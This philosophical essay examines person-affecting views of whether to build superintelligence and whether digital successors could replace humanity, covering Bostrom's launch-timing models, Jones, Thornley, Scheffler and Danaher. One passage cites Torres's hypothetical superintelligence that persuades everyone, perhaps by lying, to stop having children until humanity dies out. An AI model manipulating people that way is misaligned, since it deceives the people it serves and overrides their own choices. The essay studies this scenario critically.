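In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk would be worth taking to develop AI far beyond human abilities, which might cure ageing or might kill everyone. He adopts what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people. This is a form of presentism, which is narrower than many views in this field. He leaves the impersonal perspective for later work and sets aside "arcane" matters, including aliens and digital minds with moral status. His model therefore gives no weight to the interests of human descendants or digital successors.

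Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a heart patient, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers have. The patient will probably die soon without surgery, though her risk on any given day is small. The operation could kill her, but it could also give her many healthy years. He argues that humanity is in a similar position, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

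His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

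(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *p* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, and the exact inputs make little difference. The limit is 95 per cent with Gustafsson and Kosonen's 770 years instead of 1,400, and 96 per cent with the standing example's 50 remaining years instead of 40. The limit depends mainly on whether AI conquers ageing. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if those years were also twice as good.

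The result also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom considers a discount of 3 per cent a year in his later models. Applying that discount to this simple choice reduces the limit from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years are then worth almost nothing.

### How long to wait

A patient can postpone surgery until surgeons improve. In Bostrom's second model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. His formula for the best launch date reduces to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

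(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. A year's wait costs the lives of people who die before the cure arrives, but it also makes the launch safer. The rule marks the point where the cost overtakes the gain. It gives these waiting times:

| Risk of catastrophe if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
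|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |
| **Risk at which waiting should end** | **69%** | **19%** | **3%** |

An early launch can be best for existing people whether progress on safety is fast or slow. Fast progress soon makes the launch safe. If progress is slow, waiting achieves so little that existing people do best by launching today, even with a 50% chance that everyone dies.

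This model's death rate is too high for the near term. To give people 40 more years on average, it has 2.5 per cent of them dying every year, starting now. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of 8 billion people. Most people now alive are young enough that their deaths lie decades ahead, so a short delay would result in about a third as many deaths as in the model. If the same rule is applied with the actual death rate, and risk falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting should end when the risk reaches about 6 per cent instead of 19. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so for longer delays the right stopping point lies between these two levels of risk.

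Bostrom then finds that discounting the future by 3 per cent a year lengthens the wait before launch, for example from about 9 to 11 years when the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. A better quality of life after launch shortens the wait. Diminishing returns from extra years lengthen it, because someone with a thousand years left to live gains less from another ten than someone with thirty.

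His most elaborate models separate the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use its abilities. He summarises the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his scenarios it is best to pause for some months or a few years once the system exists, and sometimes to hurry beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

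The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old and the sick have little time to wait, and the poor have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worse off favours an earlier launch. He also warns that an actual pause could go wrong in ways his models leave out. Research might move to less careful countries, or a temporary halt might become permanent. For such reasons, he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

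### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones reaches more cautious results by asking how much of AI's benefit would come as wealth and how much as longer life. In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, and Jones shows that they should stop using the AI when it reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

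How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, at a rate economists commonly assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, even if each doubling adds the same amount of well-being.

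A second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk and allows AI to reduce ordinary mortality. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the greatest risk of extinction worth taking. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however wealthy people become.

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, lifespan doubled |
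|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the last two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk unless people also live longer. Longer life has a much larger effect because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". With his discounting, the doubled lifespan alone justifies a 25 per cent risk, so growth adds hardly anything at γ = 3.

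The gap between Jones's 25 to 30 per cent and Bostrom's 97 per cent comes mainly from the models' different assumptions about how much longer people would live and how heavily to discount the future. If people in Jones's second model lived 1,400 years instead of 200, longer life alone would justify a risk of about 46 per cent, close to the 44 per cent that Bostrom's simple model gives with a 3 per cent discount. Neither figure is low, but they show that living people's interests do not justify a 97 per cent risk under every reasonable set of assumptions.

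Jones's model is not strictly person-affecting, since it also counts the welfare of people born later. With infinite wealth, unchanged lifespans and γ = 2, giving those people more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too.

### Objections to the gamble

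In a footnote, Bostrom lets *p* stand for the fraction of the population that dies at launch instead of the probability that everyone dies. One critic imagined a case in which killing 97 per cent of humanity would give the remaining 3 per cent lives of 1,400 years. The 240 million survivors would live 336 billion years in total, slightly more than the 320 billion that 8 billion people would live at 40 years each. The massacre would therefore be an improvement by the simple model's standard. The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to Bostrom's gamble, because the survivors could have descendants, whereas the gamble will probably leave nobody.

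Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out fairness and diminishing returns. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the killing would produce very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

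The first part of this reply is correct, and it limits what anyone can infer from the number. The other two parts are weaker. People who launch a system that they expect to kill everyone are doing more than letting technology advance. The gamble treats everyone equally, but it has a 97 per cent chance of killing them all. Jones raises the same issue at the end of his paper, observing that his model equates the death of 10 per cent of the population with a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and that many people would not.

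Other critics objected that AI could do worse things than kill people. Suppose a failed launch gave people lives as long as they would have had if it succeeded, but as bad as those lives would have been good. The highest tolerable risk of failure in the simple model would then drop from 97 to 49 per cent. Bostrom also adjusts the limit in the opposite direction. Because misaligned AI might not kill everyone, the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than that of extinction.

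A more damaging objection is that superintelligence may not be the only route to a long life. If ordinary medicine could bring death rates down to those of a healthy 20-year-old, *m*₀ would equal *m*₁ in the rule for when to launch, and the acceptable risk would be zero. Living people would then have no reason to take the risk for longevity, though they might still want the other benefits. Bostrom accepts part of this, calculating that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would expose them to less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. But he treats such a breakthrough as a variation on his model and never estimates its probability, which people would need to know to decide whether to wait.

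Critics also asked about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but pointed out that hardly anyone signs up. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, and took this as a reason to pause late rather than early.

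The surgery comparison raises a question about consent, since a patient accepts the risk for herself, whereas an AI launch imposes it on everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone goes ahead with a launch, and he finds it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects most people to refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to a thousand. He rejects the paternalism of overriding their choice to raise their own life expectancy.

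Bostrom's own analysis strengthens this objection. If an early launch is best for the old and sick and a later one is best for the young and healthy, no date is right for everyone, and an average gain is no substitute for the consent of those who lose. Anyone who would require consent must still explain what the dying are owed if the majority votes to wait.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that the paper only follows a single perspective to its conclusion. Bostrom has since told other critics that he regards the person-affecting stance as only one possible component of a more complex view, or as one group in a "moral parliament" where different ethical theories have votes. He thinks it is useful to study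 the components one at a time.

Considering only living people is sensible in philosophy, but the resulting waiting times are not advice, because giving even a little weight to other concerns changes them a great deal. One critic calculated how much longer people could wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. If living people considered only themselves, they should wait about 9 years and launch at a risk of 32 per cent, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. If they gave up a tenth of that, they could wait nearly 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16 per cent.

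### Uploads as survivors

Living people might also reach the far future as digital beings through uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer. Some of the digital beings of G and K could be uploads of people now alive, although the running example assumes that they are all strangers to everyone now alive.

In a variation on K, somebody scans all 8 billion people, destroying their brains in the process, and then runs each mind for a further 120 units of good digital life. If an upload is the same person, everyone has 150 units in total, compared with 80 in H. If an upload is only a replica, everyone dies with 30 units, and 8 billion new beings take their place. Under the narrow principle, the operation is required in the first case, other things being equal, and wrong in the second, although an outside observer would see the same events in both.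 For someone who is unsure whether an upload is the same person, the operation offers existing people more expected welfare than H if the probability that they survive it exceeds about 42 per cent.

Whether a person could survive being transferred from her brain to a computer depends on which theory of survival is correct. On a physical view, a person lasts only as long as enough of her brain does, so destructive scanning kills her. On the psychological view that Erler mentions, survival depends on a chain of mental connections, which a computer might continue. On a third view, survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness. The philosopher Barry Dainton suggests that such a stream could pass into a machine if engineers replaced the brain piece by piece with working silicon parts.

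Even on the psychological view, an upload that runs forever may be worth less to the original person than it seems. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that it would probably lose old memories to make room for new ones. They consider a view on which a person's connection to her later selves weakens over time. If the connection keeps 99 per cent of its strength from each year to the next, an endless life is worth as much to her now as 99 years at full strength.

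Making more copies of an uploaded person is a better way to increase the value of her future than running one copy for longer. Suppose one upload could run for four good years, or two uploads of the same person could run for three good years each. To argue that the second option is better for her, Gustafsson and Kosonen introduce a third, in which one upload runs for four years and another for one. The third option is at least as good for her as the first, because it only adds a good year. The second is better than the third, because one upload loses a year and the other gains two. If the value of copies adds up in this way, thousands of them could give someone now alive an enormous stake in the far future.

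The main alternative treats copying as a lottery in which the person has an equal chance of becoming each copy, so only the copies' average welfare counts. Oddly, this implies that adding one miserable copy can be better for her than adding two mildly happy ones. Two copies with welfare of 13 and −1 average 6, while three copies with 13, 1 and 1 average 5.

### Vast numbers of necessary people

Necessitarians count only necessary people, meaning those who will exist whatever we choose. This seems to exclude nearly everyone in the far future, so some philosophers have concluded that necessitarians should concentrate on the near term. Carl Shulman argues that this conclusion is premature, because the far future might contain vast numbers of necessary people.

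Some of them could be people now alive, if they live long enough. Others could be aliens. No effect of human choices can travel faster than light, so a civilisation a million light-years away will develop for a million years without any influence from Earth. Everyone born there before the first effects arrive will exist whatever humans do today. If those people live for centuries or longer, many will still be alive when a message or a ship from Earth follows, and how the senders behave could matter greatly to them. (A presentist would count only the aliens who are alive now.)

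This gives necessitarians a reason to care what kind of civilisation Earth produces. Human and digital successors would matter only through their effect on the aliens, so whichever treated the aliens better would be preferable. The argument depends on long-lived aliens being within reach, and nobody knows whether any are.

Shulman's last possibility is fission, in which one mind divides into several. If every copy of a living person counts as someone who already exists, the number of necessary people can grow without limit. The usual arguments for giving priority to the far future would then apply to necessitarians too, if future digital minds were largely copies of people alive today. If fission is instead a kind of death and the copies are new people, the possibility of fission changes little for necessitarians.

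### Thornley's fission problem

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that person-affecting views have problems however they count the copies of a person. He adapts a case from Parfit in which surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and continue her stream of consciousness.

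| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | never exists | never exists |
| Split A | 70 before the operation | 100 after it | 100 after it |
| Split B | 10 before the operation | 90 after it | 10 after it |
| Split C | 10 before the operation | 60 after it | 60 after it |

If Lefty and Righty both count as extra people, whose good lives give no reason to create them, then only Anna's own welfare matters, and No Split is better than Split A because it gives her 80 rather than 70. But Split A seems much better for Anna. If only Lefty woke up, Anna would have survived the operation and gained a wonderful life, and it is hard to see how this could become a loss because Righty survived too. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" A view that forbids Split A on these grounds therefore fails to track what is good for Anna, even though hers is the only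 welfare it counts.

Counting only one of the two as extra would be arbitrary, since nothing relevant distinguishes them. Counting each at half weight gives the right answer for Split A but not for Split C, which comes to 70 (10 for Anna plus 30 for each of the others), less than the 80 of No Split. Thornley argues that Split C is better for Anna than No Split. Split B would be better for her than No Split if Lefty alone survived, and adding Righty's modestly good life does not make it worse. Split C is better than Split B because it divides a larger total more equally. So half weight also leads to choosing what is worse for Anna.

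On the remaining answer, neither Lefty nor Righty is extra and both count in full, so person-affecting views face the same problems as the total view. If everyone could either live one wonderful life or divide into a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, adding up welfare favours the division. Thornley calls this Repugnant Fission. He also imagines a world in which people reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. The present generation there might have to make its own lives barely worth living for an eight-in-ten-million chance that its line continues for a billion years.

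A defender can reply that these results are less troubling than the originals because the benefits go to existing people, through their copies. Thornley answers that the mediocre lives in Repugnant Fission are in one way worse than those of newly created people, since each belongs to someone who continues a person who could have had a wonderful life. This answer is not decisive, because if copies do carry on Anna's life, choosing many mediocre branches is more like choosing a very long, dull life than like creating many strangers, and some people would find that choice reasonable.

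The reply fails when the benefits and the losses fall on different people. In K, the 100 billion digital beings could be copies of the victims, about twelve for each. If the copies count in full, each victim loses 50 units but gains about 1,500 through her copies, so the killing now counts as better under the narrow principle, where before it counted as worse. If instead all 100 billion are copies of one person, she gains 12,000 billion units and everyone else together loses 400 billion. Killing everyone then still counts as an improvement if the weak narrow principle adds up gains and losses.

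A defender could avoid this by limiting how far gains to one person can outweigh losses to others, or by appealing to a right not to be killed. Both seem reasonable, but, as Thornley points out about remedies of this kind, someone who holds an impersonal view can adopt them too, so they give no reason to prefer a person-affecting view. The problem also arises only for digital beings who continue the lives of people now alive. If engineers instead built every digital successor from scratch, none of them would continue anyone's life, and under the narrow principle K would still be wrong and G permissible.

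## Whether living people have an interest in who comes after them

In the running example, the people now alive are assumed to have 80 units each, whoever follows them. But if they would be worse off without human descendants, a narrow theorist could object to G without giving any weight to the unborn.

### Scheffler's two disasters

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after you die. He expects hardly anyone to dismiss the news just because they won't be there to see it. So people care about more than their own experiences.

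Scheffler also expects news of the asteroid to change how people live. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and most of its value lies in the patients it would save over a long period, so a researcher who knew about the asteroid would have much less reason to continue. The same is true of much political reform, building and scientific work. Yet researchers today work contentedly even though they may die before anyone finds the cure. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the survival of others matters more to us than our own, because everyone else's death would make these activities pointless and our own does not.

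The asteroid also kills your family and friends, which would be horrifying by itself. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone can still live a normal lifespan, but most people sink into apathy, and even sex and music lose much of their appeal. Scheffler does not insist on every detail of the novel. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, though probably not in friendship or relief from severe pain.

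He considers two simpler explanations for the despair. One is shock, since the characters grew up expecting humanity to continue. He replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence from the start. The other is self-interest, since the youngest will grow old with nobody to look after them. He does not believe robot carers would solve the problem. Both replies seem right, but like the conjecture, they rest on his sense of how people would feel.

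If the conjecture is even partly true, the narrow principle gives a reason against E, the future without successors. With the figures used for K, each living person has 50 units of value still to come. If knowing that nobody will follow them removes a tenth of that value, each person loses 5 units, and E is worse than H for all 8 billion.

### Danaher's artificial offspring

In G, unlike in James's novel, someone comes after the last humans. Scheffler considers this possibility in a footnote, in which a new species of nonhuman persons appears just as humanity is dying out. He thinks they might provide some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that they would seem just as good as human successors. People want what he calls a personalized relation to the future, in which the world after their death feels like a party they had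 to leave early rather than a gathering of strangers, and he doubts that the new species could give them that.

John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, is more optimistic. He accepts that people's lives have more meaning if others like them will live afterwards, and argues that this gives them a reason to make such a future more likely. He thinks artificial offspring could do this better than biological children. His reason concerns the lives of people now alive, not the welfare of the offspring, so a narrow theorist can accept it. If he is right, G might be better than H for the living.

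Danaher considers only machines that perceive the world much as humans do, share many human values and want to continue human projects to be suitable offspring. They are hardier than humans, but their abilities are at most slightly beyond the human range, because vastly superior minds might no longer care about what we care about. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, with his emotion chip installed. The digital beings of G could meet these conditions, but they need not, since a being can have a welfare level of 120 without any interest in human history.

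Danaher denies that the offspring need human genes. Because people in the infertility case mourn the absence of strangers' children as well as their own, he infers that they care about a way of life rather than biology. The case does show that people care about more than their own families, but the missing children are all human, so it doesn't show that the children's species is irrelevant.

Danaher says one advantage of artificial offspring is that they could survive long journeys to other stars. The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that Scheffler's view makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next for its meaning although the series must eventually stop. Danaher replies that hardier successors could at least postpone the end. But the living may gain little from this. Scheffler observes that people seem untroubled by the thought of humanity dying out in billions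 of years, provided it lasts for a long and indefinite time after their own deaths.

Danaher repeats the doomsday experiment to show that people could care just as much about artificial successors. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and a disaster will destroy them thirty days after you die. He expects this to cause similar despair. Perhaps it would, but the experiment compares a future with digital successors to an empty one, which is the choice between G and E. To compare G with H, we would have to ask whether the people in James's novel would recover completely if they heard that digital successors were coming.

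Danaher suggests that the two kinds of offspring could develop side by side, and he does not propose that humans stop having children. His argument therefore supports a mixed future more than it supports G.

### Which hopes need human successors

The disagreement is easier to assess one hope at a time. Most of the examples in the table come from Scheffler's lectures, and the table adds what each hope would require of those who come later.

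| What living people may hope for | What it requires of their successors |
|---|---|
| That medical research will save lives | Bodies that fall ill in the ways ours do |
| That others will enjoy their books, music or ideas | The ability to understand and enjoy them |
| That a tradition or set of values will survive | A commitment to those values |
| That a nation or community will survive | Acceptance as members of it |
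| That they will have grandchildren | A place in their own family |
| That the line of human generations will continue | Being human |

Digital beings could satisfy some of these hopes very well. A mathematician might have better readers in G than in H. Digital beings would do less for the cancer researcher's hope, because they do not get cancer, and once the last human has died, a cure is as useless in G as in E. She might take some comfort in having successors who are free of the disease, but her work would not be the reason they are free of it.

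In G, today's children never become parents, and for many people the lack of grandchildren would probably be the largest loss. Shiller expects the last humans to find company in their artificial progeny, and some people might accept a digital child into the family, as others adopt. But many would feel the loss even if nobody were forced to remain childless. Each couple may be happy to have no children while hoping that other couples will have some, so free choices could produce a future that most people regret.

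### The argument from existing preferences

A more general argument applies however people's projects fare. Most people now alive probably want humanity to continue. If digital beings replace it, that preference goes unsatisfied, which is bad for the people who have it. If nobody creates the digital beings, they never exist and therefore have no preferences to leave unsatisfied. So H is better than G.

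A couple who could have either a baby or a robot child might want the baby. Neither possible child would lose anything by never existing, but the parents would lose something if they got the robot. They can want the baby without thinking that babies matter more than robots. Similarly, someone could prefer H for the sake of living people while holding that a digital being, once created, would matter as much as any human.

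This is a good answer to the charge of speciesism, but the same reasoning would also give weight to prejudiced wishes. Suppose most people wanted the next generation to contain no members of some ethnic minority. Children who are never born have no preferences to frustrate, so the majority's wish would count in favour of that future. Living members of the minority would object, but they might be few. Most people would say a prejudiced wish should have no weight. Anyone who agrees needs a reason to think that wanting human successors is not a prejudice, and that reason cannot be merely that many people want them.

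The argument must also include everything else that living people want, such as longer and healthier lives. Most people save very little for distant generations, but this is a poor measure of how strongly they wish for humanity to continue, because no household's savings make much difference to whether humanity survives. A better test of that wish would be a vote on whether to accept a higher risk of extinction in return for a few extra years of life.

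### Preferences about what happens after death

People alive now will be dead by the time G and H differ most. On theories that equate welfare with good experiences, nothing that happens after their deaths can make their lives go worse. G can be worse for them only if the prospect of it distresses them while they are alive, which depends on what they believe. If a government convinced everyone that human generations would follow and then created digital beings instead, these theories imply that G would be as good for the living as H.

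Scheffler has a case that counts against this. Imagine people who have stopped caring about their activities because humanity is about to end. A powerful being offers either to restore humanity's future or to give everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe that humanity has a future. Scheffler thinks we would not regard these as equally good, because people who took the drug would be wrong to value their activities. He admits that the afterlife conjecture directly supports only a claim about people's attitudes. People might lose confidence in activities that were still worthwhile, and then the right response would be to reassure them.

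On other theories, events after a person's death can make her life go worse. If a researcher's lifelong project comes to nothing after she dies, her life was plausibly less successful as a result. But not every wish affects how well a person's life goes. If you hope that a stranger on a train will recover from an illness, and she does without your ever hearing of it, your own life has hardly improved. A general wish that humans exist in the year 2500 is like the hope about the stranger, except for people who have devoted much of their lives to humanity's future. For most people, then, any loss from humans being replaced after their death is probably small.

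If such losses count, then losses to the dead must count too. The dead exist in both H and G, so the narrow principle covers them, although presentism does not. They outnumber the living by more than ten to one, and most of them presumably hoped for human descendants. A loss of a tenth of a unit to each would therefore outweigh a gain of one unit to everyone now alive. Anyone unwilling to give the dead so much influence has to explain why the wishes of people now alive should still count after they die.

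### If people come to welcome digital heirs

The case for H also weakens if people change their minds. A generation that grows up with digital friends might be glad to leave the world to them. G would then satisfy that generation's wishes better than H, and the argument from preferences gives no reason to regret the change in preferences.

As long as people want human successors, the argument gives each generation its own reason to have another, which the ban on killing cannot do. Humanity could continue for a very long time on that basis, but any generation that stopped wanting successors could end it.

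How people change their minds may matter. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If it did so by lying, people could complain that it had manipulated them into giving up something they wanted, but if its arguments were good, it is hard to see what they could complain about. A defender of H might count only the preferences people would have after careful and informed reflection, but nobody knows whether those would favour human successors.

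### How large the loss would have to be

Under the narrow principle, any net loss to existing people in G is enough to favour H, but there may be no net loss even if most of them prefer H. Suppose 7 billion people each lose 2 units in G because no humans will follow them, while 1 billion enthusiasts each gain 10. The losses come to 14 billion units and the gains to 10 billion, so H is better under the weak narrow principle if gains and losses are summed. If the enthusiasts gained 15 each, G would be better. The Pareto Principle does not rank the two futures in either case, because each is better for somebody.

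The required loss is far larger if bringing people into existence can benefit them. If these existential benefits count fully, each living person would have to lose 500 units, more than six times the value of an entire life in the example, to offset the successors' advantage in G. Even on a Two-Tier View that gives existential benefits a hundredth of the usual weight, each would have to lose 5 units, a tenth of what the living have left. The afterlife conjecture can therefore justify keeping human successors only for someone who gives existential benefits very little weight.

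Five extra good years from better medicine would make up for the loss of 5 units, but they count in favour of G only if the human future requires doing without the AI or waiting longer for it. Otherwise, AI that can provide those years in G could also provide them in H. The interest in human descendants is then a reason to go on having children, but not a reason to avoid building AI.

That interest does not require 100 billion humans, either. A much smaller human population, living alongside digital beings, might satisfy nearly everyone's hopes for grandchildren and for the continuation of the species. So even if the living lose substantially in G, it does not follow that H is better than a mixed future.

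### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes two things that might be bad about extinction: going extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, and being extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or cuts lives short. The disagreement is about whether the condition is also bad.

Suppose a disaster kills more and more people over a week until everyone is dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, the outcome gets worse with each death, but the fact that no one is left doesn't make it any worse. On further-loss views, it becomes much worse when the last person dies, because of the happiness, art or knowledge that will never exist. On pro-extinctionist views, it becomes better then, perhaps because human suffering has ended, though most people who hold such views still oppose killing anyone.

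The narrow view, as the earlier sections applied it, is an equivalence view, and Torres gives Narveson as an example. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that existing people could not reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if extinction had no involuntary bad effects on them.

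An equivalence theorist can still count the despair that Scheffler describes. Torres, who favours this kind of view with some qualifications, argues that extinction may cause suffering that other disasters do not, because people can no longer tell one another that it isn't the end of the world. This suffering is part of the process of going extinct. A hope that fails after everyone has died is harder to classify, since it involves neither suffering nor an early death. Someone who thinks that such failures harm the dead should say that being extinct is itself bad, but bad *for* the people who used to exist. That is a further loss but still a person-affecting one, so the boundary between the two positions is less sharp than it appears in Torres's diagram.

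Whether G counts as extinction depends on what "human" means. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill extend "human" to non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. On these definitions, humanity could survive in both G and K. The ambiguity also affects the argument from preferences, because people who say they want humanity to survive may or may not object to digital successors.

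### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Many people who object to G would say that humanity is worth preserving, not that G is bad for them. Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, defends a view of this kind. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end, and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. He contrasts this with maximising the number of happy lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, likewise distinguishes the value of adding flourishing lives from the importance of conserving valuable things that already exist.

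The choice between H and G depends heavily on this difference. If happy lives are what count, digital beings can supply them, and in the running example they supply more. But their happiness can't replace humanity if humanity is what we should conserve.

Frick's reason to sustain humanity is not person-affecting. Suppose that everyone now alive looks forward to having digital successors and would be slightly happier in G. The argument from preferences then favours G, but Frick's reason still applies. The weak narrow principle allows such a reason, whereas someone who accepts the strong telic principle cannot use it to rank G below H.

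Some of the preferences she does count may also rest on a belief she must reject. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable. Many people want humanity to survive because they believe that its survival is good in itself. On the strong principle, that belief is false if it implies that extinction could be worse without being worse for anyone. She can still say that disappointing these people harms them, but she is then protecting humanity to satisfy a wish that she thinks is based on a mistake.

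Whether Frick's view counts against G depends on what humanity is. The essay *‘Humanity’* suggests that most people, when pressed, do not identify humanity with all living humans but treat it almost as a corporate entity, independent of its parts. An orchestra, for example, can outlast all its original players. If humanity is like that, and digital beings could join it and carry on its practices, then G might preserve what Frick wants to sustain.
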